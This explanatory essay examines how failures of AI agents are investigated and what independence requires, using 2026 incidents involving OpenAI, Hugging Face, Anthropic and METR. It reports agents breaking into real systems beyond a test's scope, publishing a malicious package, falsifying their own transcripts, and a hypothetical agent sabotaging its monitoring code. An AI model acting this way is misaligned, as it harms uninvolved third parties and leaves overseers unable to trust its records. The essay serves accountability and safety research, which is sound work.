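# Neutral investigation of AI failures and what institutional independence requires

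## What an investigation of an AI failure involves

Investigators of an AI failure try to establish what happened, and why, after an AI system has caused harm or acted against the intentions of its developer, the company that trained it. They borrow many of their methods from the study of air crashes and industrial accidents. The big difference is that the evidence is usually on the servers of the company whose system failed.

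In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own by running code and using other software) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking skills. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion only on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

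Hugging Face had the logs of its own servers, from which a good engineer can tell what an intruder did. OpenAI had the agents, their instructions and their transcripts, which record the agents' actions and, where the company keeps it, their written reasoning. Without OpenAI's records, nobody can say much about why the agents did this. But OpenAI has a large stake in the answer, which raises the question of who should investigate.

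### Incidents, investigations, evaluations and audits

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the OECD's definition of an AI incident. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates human rights or certain legal obligations, or damages property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard.

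METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, uses a different definition. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and scores each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception. Twenty-five of the cases involve both. "Failure" here covers events that meet either definition, and some meet only one. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice by mistake and injures someone has caused an incident under the OECD's definition, but the case would not belong on METR's list. METR's list would include an agent that fakes a test result and is caught before anyone relies on it, though the OECD would count this as a hazard at most.

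A forensic investigation uses preserved evidence to reconstruct what happened in a failure and why. One example is working out from transcripts how OpenAI's agents got from a test into another company's servers. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, usually before any failure or apart from one. ExploitGym, the benchmark those agents were working on, is an evaluation in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. An audit checks a company's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard. For example, if a developer promises in its safety policy to keep every transcript for a year, an auditor would sample runs from the past year and check whether their transcripts were kept.

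People often cite evaluations as reassurance about questions that only an investigation could answer. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a clean result on the final version would have given no information about it.

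An evaluation can also turn into an incident. Scientific American reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, declared a security incident in its own tests after monitoring detected unusual network traffic. One agent had targeted a human software maintainer, who rejected its code. Across 122 runs with seven models, the institute found 19 actions in 10 runs that went beyond the intended scope of the test. The institute had moved from evaluating models to investigating an incident to which it was itself a party.

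### The stages

The first step is to stop the harm and save the evidence. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that sells failure analysis, recommends preserving all relevant data on the state of the system and building one timeline across the AI model, the surrounding software and any physical equipment. For agents, Ezell and colleagues consider the most important records to be activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. They want developers and the businesses that deploy agents to keep these and give them to investigators on request. Voluntary incident databases mostly lack sensitive information such as an agent's written reasoning.

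For this stage, *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* recommends keeping observed behaviour separate from interpretation, at least for a while. For example, "The agent deleted a log file at 14:05" is an observation, while "The agent covered its tracks" is an interpretation that is hard to remove once it is in the first internal memo.

Investigators next establish the sequence of events, which can take a lot of work. When METR examined the Hugging Face incident, the transcripts it received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To check how complete their evidence was, they also drew 100 random messages that agents had sent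 one another and looked for the corresponding actions in the transcripts. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main channel on the relevant days.

With a sequence in hand, the investigator can look for causes. Ezell and colleagues sort them into three groups:

- System factors are choices the developer made: training data and feedback, learning methods, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model (the system prompt), and the code that connects the model to its tools.
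- Contextual factors come from the particular use: how the user framed the task, which tools the agent had, what information it met.
- Cognitive errors are breakdowns in the agent's own handling of the task, such as misreading a request.

If an agent reads a web page with malicious instructions hidden in it and then sends its user's private data to a stranger, the error closest to the harm is that the agent treated text on the page as an order. The page itself, which is context, and the developer's failure to filter what the agent reads, which is a system factor, both contributed to that error. Each of these causes requires a different fix, often by a different party, so the choice of which one to call "the" cause is rarely neutral.

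System factors can be hard to identify, even for the people who built the system. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI's tentative explanation, which Ezell and colleagues cite, was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination.

Investigators still need to test a plausible cause. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, imagine a coding agent caught putting a bug into the code that monitors it. This looks like sabotage by a scheming agent, but language models do odd things, and the agent may have been confused or made a mistake. These explanations call for very different remedies. The record so far favours caution, since according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, researchers who dug into alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

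Investigators can test whether the bugs came from confusion or sabotage by running the model again and varying one condition at a time. If the agent writes similar bugs in code unrelated to monitoring, confusion becomes the better explanation. If the bugs appear only in monitoring code, and disappear when the instructions no longer mention that the code monitors the agent, the case for sabotage gets stronger.

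Rerunning a language model may not reproduce a failure, because the model normally produces its output partly at random. Exponent suggests fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices, so that a run repeats as closely as possible. This helps reproduce a single event, but an investigator who wants to know how often a behaviour occurs needs many runs with different seeds. If the behaviour occurs in a share p of runs, the probability of missing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. In the UK institute's tests, 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, went out of scope. At that rate, someone who repeated the test 20 times would have an 18% chance of seeing nothing wrong. (The 8% pools seven models, so it is only a rough guide to any one of them.) For a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred runs, an investigator needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it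 at least once. A failure to reproduce a behaviour is therefore weak evidence unless the number of attempts is reported.

The last two stages are the report and the recommendations. A useful report gives the findings, the evidence for each and the limits of that evidence. The recommendations set out who should change what. There are few detailed rules for any of this. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but that the EU had not yet explained how to do this analysis or what information to base it on.

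### What is peculiar to AI

After an air crash, investigators can usually collect wreckage, and other aircraft of the same type are flying elsewhere. An unreleased AI model, its transcripts and its training data exist only on the developer's machines. If the developer switches the model off, nobody outside can rerun it. This happened in the Hugging Face case, where METR could not query the main model involved and OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not either. There may be good safety reasons for locking such a model away, but doing so still prevents investigators from testing it.

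*The First 72 Hours* points out that in the first hours after a failure, the developer has the fastest access to the technical evidence but is also under financial, reputational and political pressure to produce a coherent story quickly. The developer may therefore be the institution least ready to judge what the evidence means.

Investigators also have to work through a large volume of records. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the intruder, most of which led nowhere. METR had more to read, with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its three investigators could not read all of that in their six days on OpenAI's premises, so they handed most of the reading to other AI agents. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check, and made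 errors that the investigators took some time to catch.

An aircraft also cannot rewrite its flight recorder, but some of these agents tried to falsify their transcripts. METR found faked entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, where the recorded command was not the one the agent had run. All the fakes it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out that others had gone undetected.

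### METR's proposal of July 2026

Shortly after OpenAI admitted the break-in, METR described a proper inquiry. It said developers should log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, and that independent researchers should lead those investigations or at least review them closely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the questions for such an inquiry in two groups.

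Some questions are about the misbehaviour itself. Investigators ask which models took part, under what conditions, and with what safeguards running. They also ask how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident, whether the agents took active steps to deceive people, whether separate copies of a model worked together, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Other questions are about the behaviour's origins. Investigators ask whether they can trace it to particular training runs that rewarded it, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the root causes.

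To answer these, METR wants outside investigators to have:

- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interviews with staff
- the ability to run AI classifiers over the training data, for instance to count how often similar incidents happened during training

For an even deeper investigation, METR adds ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model's behaviour changes. An investigation on this scale could take weeks or months, and METR accepts that narrower ones can give the public basic facts sooner.

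Some parts of an investigation demand much more of a developer than others. Investigators can reconstruct most of what happened from transcripts and interviews. To find out where the behaviour came from, they need the model and the training data, which developers guard most closely. METR's later inquiry, in August, was of the narrower kind and did not examine whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse, or how training had produced the behaviour.

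### Who investigates

The developer nearly always investigates first, because it can start within the hour and needs nobody's permission. The victim may also investigate using its own logs, as Hugging Face did. Consultancies such as Exponent bring experience from older branches of engineering and work for whoever hires them, which may be a company preparing for a lawsuit. Nonprofits such as METR have expertise in AI agents but no legal right to enter anyone's offices. On August 26, 2026, OpenAI's report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face came out alongside an outside report by METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages respectively.

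Public bodies range from technical institutes like Britain's to legislatures. On September 30, 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where METR's president spoke (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Legislators can question people in public at a hearing, but hearings are poorly suited to reading transcripts. Courts can order a company to hand over documents and can hear experts from both sides. But courts decide whether someone is liable, and if the parties settle, the public may never learn what caused the failure.

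### Conflict of interest and independence

All of these investigators have interests of their own. A conflict of interest is a secondary interest that risks distorting a professional judgment, whether or not it does. Bias is a systematic distortion in how someone chooses questions, weighs evidence or words conclusions. An investigator who owns shares in the developer has a conflict of interest even if every finding is correct. An investigator who has no stake but is sure that every misbehaving agent is scheming is biased without having a conflict. Contracts and bank statements can reveal a conflict before the work begins, while bias shows up, if at all, when someone compares the findings with better evidence or other people's findings.

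Independence is freedom from control by a named party over a named decision. "Is this investigator independent?" is therefore an incomplete question, and the full version asks from whom, and over what. An investigator can be free of the developer's money and still depend on it for every document. Seven decisions give a party the chance to steer an investigation, and they serve as its control points:

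- Start: who decides that an investigation will happen. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood for theirs.
- Scope: who sets the questions, the dates and the systems to examine. OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13, 2026.
- Staff: who picks the investigators and can dismiss them or keep them out of the building.
- Money: who pays, and in what form. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.
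- Evidence: who selects the records. METR could ask for data but could not fetch any from OpenAI's systems itself.
- Publication: who can block, cut, delay or reword the report. When METR reviewed part of a risk report by the developer Anthropic, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change.
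- Follow-up: who decides whether the recommendations lead to anything, and whether the investigators may come back and check.

Freedom at one of these points does not make up for control at another. A right to publish everything is worth little if the scope excludes the most important question. A power also limits independence when its holder does not use it. Anthropic never exercised its veto, but the reviewers knew throughout the writing that it could.

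Financial auditors have worked on the problem of independence for longer than anyone in AI, and the international code of ethics for accountants requires two kinds. Independence of mind (also called independence in fact) means that nothing compromises the auditor's judgment. Independence in appearance fails when a reasonable and informed outsider would be likely to conclude that something has compromised it. The code includes the second requirement because nobody can observe an auditor's state of mind, and a report that readers distrust is of little use to them even when it is right.

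Readers can praise an investigation and still distrust the terms under which it was done, as responses to METR's August report show. Under the LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader thought the investigators had done a great job but wrote that it could not be called independent "in any sense", since OpenAI could redact it and could refuse access next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators back in for more data when the first batch fell short.

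The code lists five threats to independence. Self-interest arises when the investigator stands to gain or lose by the result, for example because a large share of its income comes from the developer. Self-review arises when investigators must judge their own earlier work, as when an evaluator that found a model safe must later explain why the model failed. Advocacy means that the investigator has promoted the client's position, perhaps as its expert in court, and now has to assess that position. Familiarity is the sympathy that grows out of long or close relations. Intimidation is real or perceived pressure that deters the investigator from acting objectively, such as a threat to withdraw access. The code requires accountants to identify these threats, judge how serious they are, and then remove the cause, apply safeguards that reduce the threat to an acceptable level, or turn the job down.

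METR is unusually frank in its report about something close to the first and last of these. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledge that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The investigation also involved a form of self-review that the accountants' code, written for people and firms, did not anticipate. METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the last and largest dataset came from agents running on that same model. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

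## The case for outside investigators and the case against

If even a frank outside investigator has interests of its own, it has to add something that the developer's own staff cannot. The usual argument that it does has four premises:

1. Developers decide what the public learns about their failures.
2. They gain from a mild account, in which the failure was small or the fault lay in something cheap to fix.
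3. Outsiders who see the evidence can tell when an account is too mild, and will correct it.
4. The corrected lessons reach rival developers and the public, who would otherwise repeat the mistake or misjudge the danger.

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) promotes a bill that would license private verifiers. Freedman runs the organisation Fathom. The article emphasises disclosure most. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just admitted that their models had broken into other companies' systems, and it points out that the public knew this only because the companies chose to reveal it. That is not quite right for OpenAI, since Hugging Face had disclosed the attack first. The point fits Anthropic much better. Its models had broken into three organisations, and the two it had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

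Outsiders do sometimes find evidence themselves. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, reports that someone called Boyd correctly identified a malicious software package that one of Anthropic's models had uploaded to a public registry. But Boyd dated the write-up to roughly early August, after Anthropic had publicly disclosed that such a package existed.

Developers have a motive to give a mild account of a failure. A test environment that was set up wrongly can be fixed, but if the model is disposed to do harm when a task gets difficult, the developer may have to retrain it, and customers may wonder what else it does. This motive doesn't prove that any developer has made a failure sound milder than it was.

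There is decent evidence that outsiders with access will publicly contradict a developer. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material and did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the next such report, METR agreed that the risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both reviews assessed a risk argument, though, which is a different task from reconstructing a failure.

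Rivals can learn from a company's own disclosure before any outside investigator reports. On July 21, OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Two days later, with no outside report yet available, Anthropic started searching its own records for something similar. Others in the industry wanted more than OpenAI had given them. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at a rival, requesting a detailed transcript and asking whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking. More detail would probably spread more lessons.

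### Anthropic's two accounts of the same incidents

Anthropic's findings from its records are the best available test of the argument, because the company diagnosed the same events twice and reached different conclusions.

The setting was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A contractor called Irregular had built the environments. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30 after a review of 141,006 test runs, describes what followed:

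- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, and kept going after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
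- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic judged all this to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and an alignment failure is one in which the model itself is disposed to act against its developer's intentions. In Anthropic's view, the models had been misinformed and attacked real systems because they thought the systems were fake.

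The evidence for that diagnosis was mostly what the models had written in their reasoning, but the July document also contains evidence against it. Mythos 5 had noted early on that if this was the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because it took the systems' 2026 date as a sign of staging. Anthropic conceded in July that the model's behaviour fell short, but kept the diagnosis.

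The diagnosis soon changed. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported the incident in its own tests, in which Mythos 5 again took unauthorised actions on the live internet. This time the testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain that episode. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the July incidents as a security failure plus two alignment problems (motivated reasoning and recklessness), though it still held that the test set-up had contributed.

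In its full reassessment on September 9, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. This time its researchers had run experiments, in which they showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probably real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real after only three of its actions, or 1%.

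That comparison somewhat overstates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the model in the incident could ignore the matter, as it did for 27% of its actions. The copies also had not seen the prompt that ruled out internet access, which would have made the model more likely to think the outputs were simulated. Still, the model attributed 72% of the outputs to the simulation, which is hard to reconcile with its copies judging most of them real.

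A second experiment seems more damaging to the July account. If Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it believed they were fake, weakening that belief should reduce the attacks. The researchers went back to a point just before the model committed to uploading the package, edited the record to make the internet look more obviously real, and let the model continue from there many times. The share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at around 45%. Only a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route.

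Anthropic acknowledges that AI graders classified most of the outputs, that the edited records imperfectly reproduce the real situation, and that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. It also still trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions more than the newer methods, which is slightly at odds with its account of what went wrong in July.

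The case may not have needed an outside investigator. Anthropic had agreed to an independent investigation by METR, but it corrected its own first account after six weeks, before METR had reported anything. An outsider without the training history also could not have found some of what Anthropic admitted. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the other version, which staff found more usable, and is now reasonably confident that leaving out those exercises was a mistake.

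On the other hand, outside scrutiny had an effect before it formally began. In August, while assembling material to send to METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the July search had missed. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* calls METR's role as the trigger the part of the mechanism that worked best. Anthropic had also been in talks with METR since July, so the people writing the September assessment knew that someone else would go through the same records. There is no way to know how candid they would have been otherwise.

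I don't think the incidents settle the argument for either side, because they are much more relevant to some of its premises than to others.

They strongly support the claim that developers control disclosure, and the first account was the milder one. But they give little direct support to the claim that outsiders make the corrections. Anthropic blamed the July error on its wish to disclose quickly, and an outsider in the same hurry might have made the same error. Anthropic could also have published the facts in July without settling on a diagnosis.

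### Objections

Outsiders know less than insiders, often much less. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release, it had ordinary remote access to the model, 38 difficult software tasks and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. It could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. An investigator with the same access probably couldn't explain why the model published a malicious package. But Anthropic admits that its own pre-release checks also gave no warning of misalignment this severe. And much of the outsiders' ignorance comes from the terms of access, which a developer can change. Even with better access, an outside investigator would lack the staff's expertise about how a particular model was trained, and would need them as witnesses.

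Giving outside investigators access to internal records creates risks. Each additional reader could leak them, and transcripts of a successful attack may show others how to repeat it. Developers also worry that disclosure will help rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The best reply is that secrecy justifies limiting what investigators publish much more than limiting what they see. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that the cuts had affected the evidence behind them, but readers have to take more on trust.

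A weak review may be worse than none if people mistake it for a strong one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's account contains a serious error, and a light review then finds nothing. If the review would catch such an error 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the reader should now put the chance at about 15%. A reader who wrongly assumes the review would catch 90% of such errors will put it at about 2%, and most of that drop is unjustified.

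It helps when a review states its limits clearly. Jurkovic and colleagues open their review of another part of Anthropic's August report by stating that they worked from that report alone and that the review is relatively lightweight. People who read the review will not be misled, but those who hear only that METR reviewed the report may be, and a reviewer has little control over that.

The objection about fear of publicity is harder to answer. Anthropic searched for incidents that the victims had not noticed and published what it found. If doing so leads to a hostile inquiry, another developer may decide not to look. Freedman and Hadfield would reply that this is why safety should not rest on voluntary disclosure. But a duty to disclose only covers what a company knows, so without a duty to search, companies would benefit from not looking. Developers would also have less to fear if investigators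 did not assign blame. Fear of publicity did not stop Anthropic from publishing nine days after OpenAI's admission, while OpenAI was facing loud demands for more detail. However, that is only one company, and it could present its own incidents as less alarming than OpenAI's.

Finally, courts and regulators can already investigate, and unlike METR, they can compel evidence. But a lawsuit normally needs a victim who knows about the harm, and in Anthropic's case, the two victims the company had reached did not know until it told them. Courts are also mainly concerned with liability. The objection does show that outside investigation need not be done by a private nonprofit working by invitation.

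### Two partisans instead of one neutral investigator

In inquisitorial court procedure, more common in continental Europe, a judge or other official leads the inquiry. In adversarial procedure, typical of Britain and the United States, each side investigates and argues its own case before a judge or jury. An AI failure could likewise have two openly partisan investigators, one arguing for the developer and one against.

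*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) made an influential economic case for partisans. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out the model and extends it. In a simple example of the model, an AI agent escapes from a contractor's test environment and damages someone else's systems. A board has to decide whether the developer pays, the contractor pays, or they split the bill. If the board sees evidence of fault on one side only, that side pays. If it sees evidence against both, or against neither, they split the bill.

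An investigator who looks into either party's conduct spends one unit of effort and finds evidence 40% of the time. The board cannot verify how hard an investigator searched or write a contract based on the quality of the evidence, so it can base pay only on the final decision.

Start with a single investigator who is supposed to look into both parties. If the board pays for a split bill, the investigator can earn the money by doing nothing. So it pays only when one side has to bear the whole cost. The chance of that outcome depends on the effort:

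- With no search, it is zero.
- With a search into one party, it is 40%.
- With a search into both, it is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%.

The second search raises the chance of earning the reward by only 8 percentage points, because its findings may cancel those of the first. For that increase to be worth one unit of effort, the reward has to be 1/0.08, or 12.5 units. The board then expects to pay 0.48 × 12.5 = 6 units for two units of work. If x is the chance that a search finds evidence, the second search adds x(1 − 2x) to the chance of a reward. This is zero at x = 50% and negative above that, so no reward of this kind will get both searches done when x is 50% or more.

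An investigator also has an incentive to hide evidence. One who has found evidence against both parties earns nothing by handing it all over, but earns 12.5 units by hiding the evidence against one of them.

Now suppose the board hires two advocates, one paid only if the developer bears the whole cost and the other only if the contractor does. An advocate wins by finding evidence when her opponent finds none, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. A reward of 1/0.24, or about 4.17 units, is therefore enough to make searching worthwhile. Each advocate expects to earn one unit, which matches the work she puts in, so the board gets both searches for an expected two units. An advocate still has reason to hide evidence that hurts her own side, but the other advocate now has a reason to look for it.

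The arrangement gets more expensive when evidence arrives over time. Beniers and colleagues show that once one advocate has found something early, the other can hope for a split bill at best, and will stop searching unless the board rewards that outcome too. But rewarding a split bill brings back the problem of rewarding idleness. They propose that the advocates take turns, so that the board sees what the first has found before it sets the second one's reward. In the example, 2.5 units would then be enough. The drawback is a slower decision or a less complete search.

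How far this argument applies to AI failures depends on two assumptions. One is that investigators' pay depends on the decision. A fixed salary gives an investigator no financial reason to hide evidence or to put in extra effort. But according to the abstract of *Partisan Advocates*, partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial experts even when contracts can reward the information itself, so the argument does not rest entirely on tying pay to the decision.

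The advocates model is a better guide to disputes about liability than to what went wrong, because it also assumes that opposing evidence cancels out. That assumption makes sense for deciding how much someone owes, but much less sense for identifying causes. A badly configured test and a reckless model can both have contributed to the same break-in, and a good report would include both.

Other theorists disagree about which procedure is better. Shin (1996), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found the adversarial one strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither is always better. In their model, an adversarial court compares each side's most favourable piece of evidence, while an ideal inquisitor takes the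 average of a sample. The parties are better informed than the inquisitor but lack its neutrality. Kim (2014), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, found that advocates put in more effort, but a later paper by Kim shows that letting litigants choose the experts can make decisions less accurate than appointing them centrally.

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran the classic experiments in the 1970s. In one, participants played lawyers who could buy facts about a case. Those who represented one side and started with unfavourable facts tended to keep buying, so the weaker side got a more diligent search. The judge then saw a case that looked more even than it was. In an investigation of an AI failure, this effect could help correct a one-sided first account, but it could also cast undue doubt on an accurate one.

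Experimental subjects also prefer adversarial procedure, whatever system they are used to, according to Crombag's *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (2003). This favours it if the aim is a result that both sides will accept, but it is not evidence that the procedure is accurate.

### When one side holds all the evidence

In the example, both advocates had the same chance of finding evidence. After an AI failure, though, the developer's advocate can ask colleagues for the transcripts, while the opponent gets only what the developer hands over.

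Suppose this cuts the opponent's chance of finding evidence from 40% to 5%. At the old reward of 4.17 units, the opponent expects to earn 0.05 × 0.6 × 4.17, or about 0.13 units, for one unit of effort, so it gives up. The contractor now bears the whole bill in 40% of cases instead of 24%, and the developer never does. The board could restart the search by raising the reward to about 33 units, but that would not give the opponent access to the developer's servers. The developer would still bear the whole bill in only 3% of cases, against 38% for the contractor.

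Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Information gatekeepers*, two adversaries pay to gather public information that may sway a decision maker. The theory predicts that when information becomes more expensive for one adversary, that adversary collects less and the other collects more. Subjects behaved much as predicted. Unequal budgets are a related problem. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at lower social cost, but that the parties' wealth limits what they can investigate. When it does, an inquisitorial system may be better because the state controls the spending. The victims of an AI agent will rarely have as much to spend as its developer.

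Partisans look much more useful once both sides have the same records. The Mythos 5 transcript already contained the model's remark that a real attack would not be okay. The July diagnosis lacked somebody with a reason to build a case on that remark and to ask for the experiments that Anthropic ran later. An opposing investigator with the full transcripts and the ability to rerun the model could have done both.

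Even without equal access, a decision maker can sometimes use silence as evidence. Beniers and colleagues describe an earlier model by Milgrom and Roberts in which interested parties can conceal information but cannot falsify it, and a sophisticated decision maker draws conclusions from what they leave out. If a developer keeps transcripts of every test and refuses to produce the one from the night of the break-in, a board can assume the worst. This works only if the board knows the record exists and the developer knows what is in it. When Anthropic published its July account, neither condition held for the transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

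## Whether an account of causes can be neutral

Partisan investigators would be less attractive if neutral ones were easy to find. How hard they are to find depends on what "neutral" means, and people who argue about investigations use the word in at least four ways:

- No stake: the investigator gains and loses nothing by the result.
- Equal treatment: the investigator asks every party the same questions and holds their evidence to the same standard.
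- No value judgments: the findings depend only on facts and logic, whatever anyone thinks is good, bad or important.
- Acceptability: every party, or at least every reasonable one, can accept the report.

An investigator can have one of these without the others. A retired engineer with no money in AI might check all of a contractor's claims against the logs but mostly take the developer's word, because she thinks large companies are careful. She would have no stake, but she would not be treating the parties alike. Anthropic's staff had an obvious stake when they reassessed their own model's break-ins in September 2026, yet they rejected the mild diagnosis their company had published in July.

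An investigator can treat all parties equally and still make strong value judgments. They might decide to report any suspected fault that is at least 10% likely to be real, whether it is the developer's, the contractor's or the victim's. This rule favours none of them, but only someone who thinks missed faults are much worse than false accusations would adopt it.

Whether the parties accept an account also doesn't settle whether it is neutral in the other senses. A developer and its contractor might both sign a report that blames the failure entirely on the carelessness of a victim who was not consulted. Both sides of a lawsuit may reject a bare timeline, one because it leaves out the negligence and the other because it leaves out how hard the problem was.

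### Choosing causes

A well-known philosophical objection holds that no account of causes can be free of value judgments. Every failure has many causes, in the sense of things without which it would not have happened. A report cannot list them all, so investigators have to choose which to include and how far back to trace. Their choices depend on norms, which are ideas about what is normal or how people and things ought to behave. People disagree about these norms, so investigators take a side whatever they choose.

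A much simplified model of the Hugging Face attack illustrates the start of this argument. Suppose the attack (A) happens only if the agents are disposed to cheat (D), their task is impossible (I) and a route to the internet is open (R). Suppose also that they are disposed to cheat only if their training rewarded cheating (T). Then:

D = T
A = D ∧ I ∧ R

The sign ∧ means "and". If T, I or R is false, there is no attack. Nothing in the equations makes one of the three more of a cause than the others.

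In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) call this kind of information causal structure. Someone who knows it can already predict the effect of any change to the system, yet people also single out one factor as the actual cause. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that these judgments are useful because they pick out suitable targets for intervention. A student who fails a test could truthfully say that she would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten her teacher or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the second thought is useful to her.

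Norms affect which factor people pick as the cause. In an experiment that Hitchcock and Knobe describe, participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are not. One morning an assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left. Participants tended to agree that Professor Smith caused the problem, with an average rating of 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who rated the same statement about the assistant tended to disagree.

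The legal scholars H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré had noticed something similar much earlier. They argued in *Causation in the Law* that courts rely on the everyday distinction between causes and mere conditions. People say that a spark caused a fire and treat the oxygen as a condition, because oxygen is always there. On their account, abnormal conditions and voluntary actions tend to count as causes. If a neighbour deliberately weakens a roof and it later collapses, people name the neighbour as the cause, rather than the state of the beams. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds that psychology experiments support both principles.

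*Causation Outside the Law*, by Lipton, explains that Hart and Honoré thought the line between causes and conditions was often a matter of fact rather than legal policy. If they are right, an investigator who follows ordinary usage is only describing what happened. This is plausible for a fire, where everyone agrees that oxygen is normal and a spark is not. It is much less convincing for AI agents, because people may disagree about whether it is abnormal for a model to look for a shortcut in a test, or for a company to leave one open.

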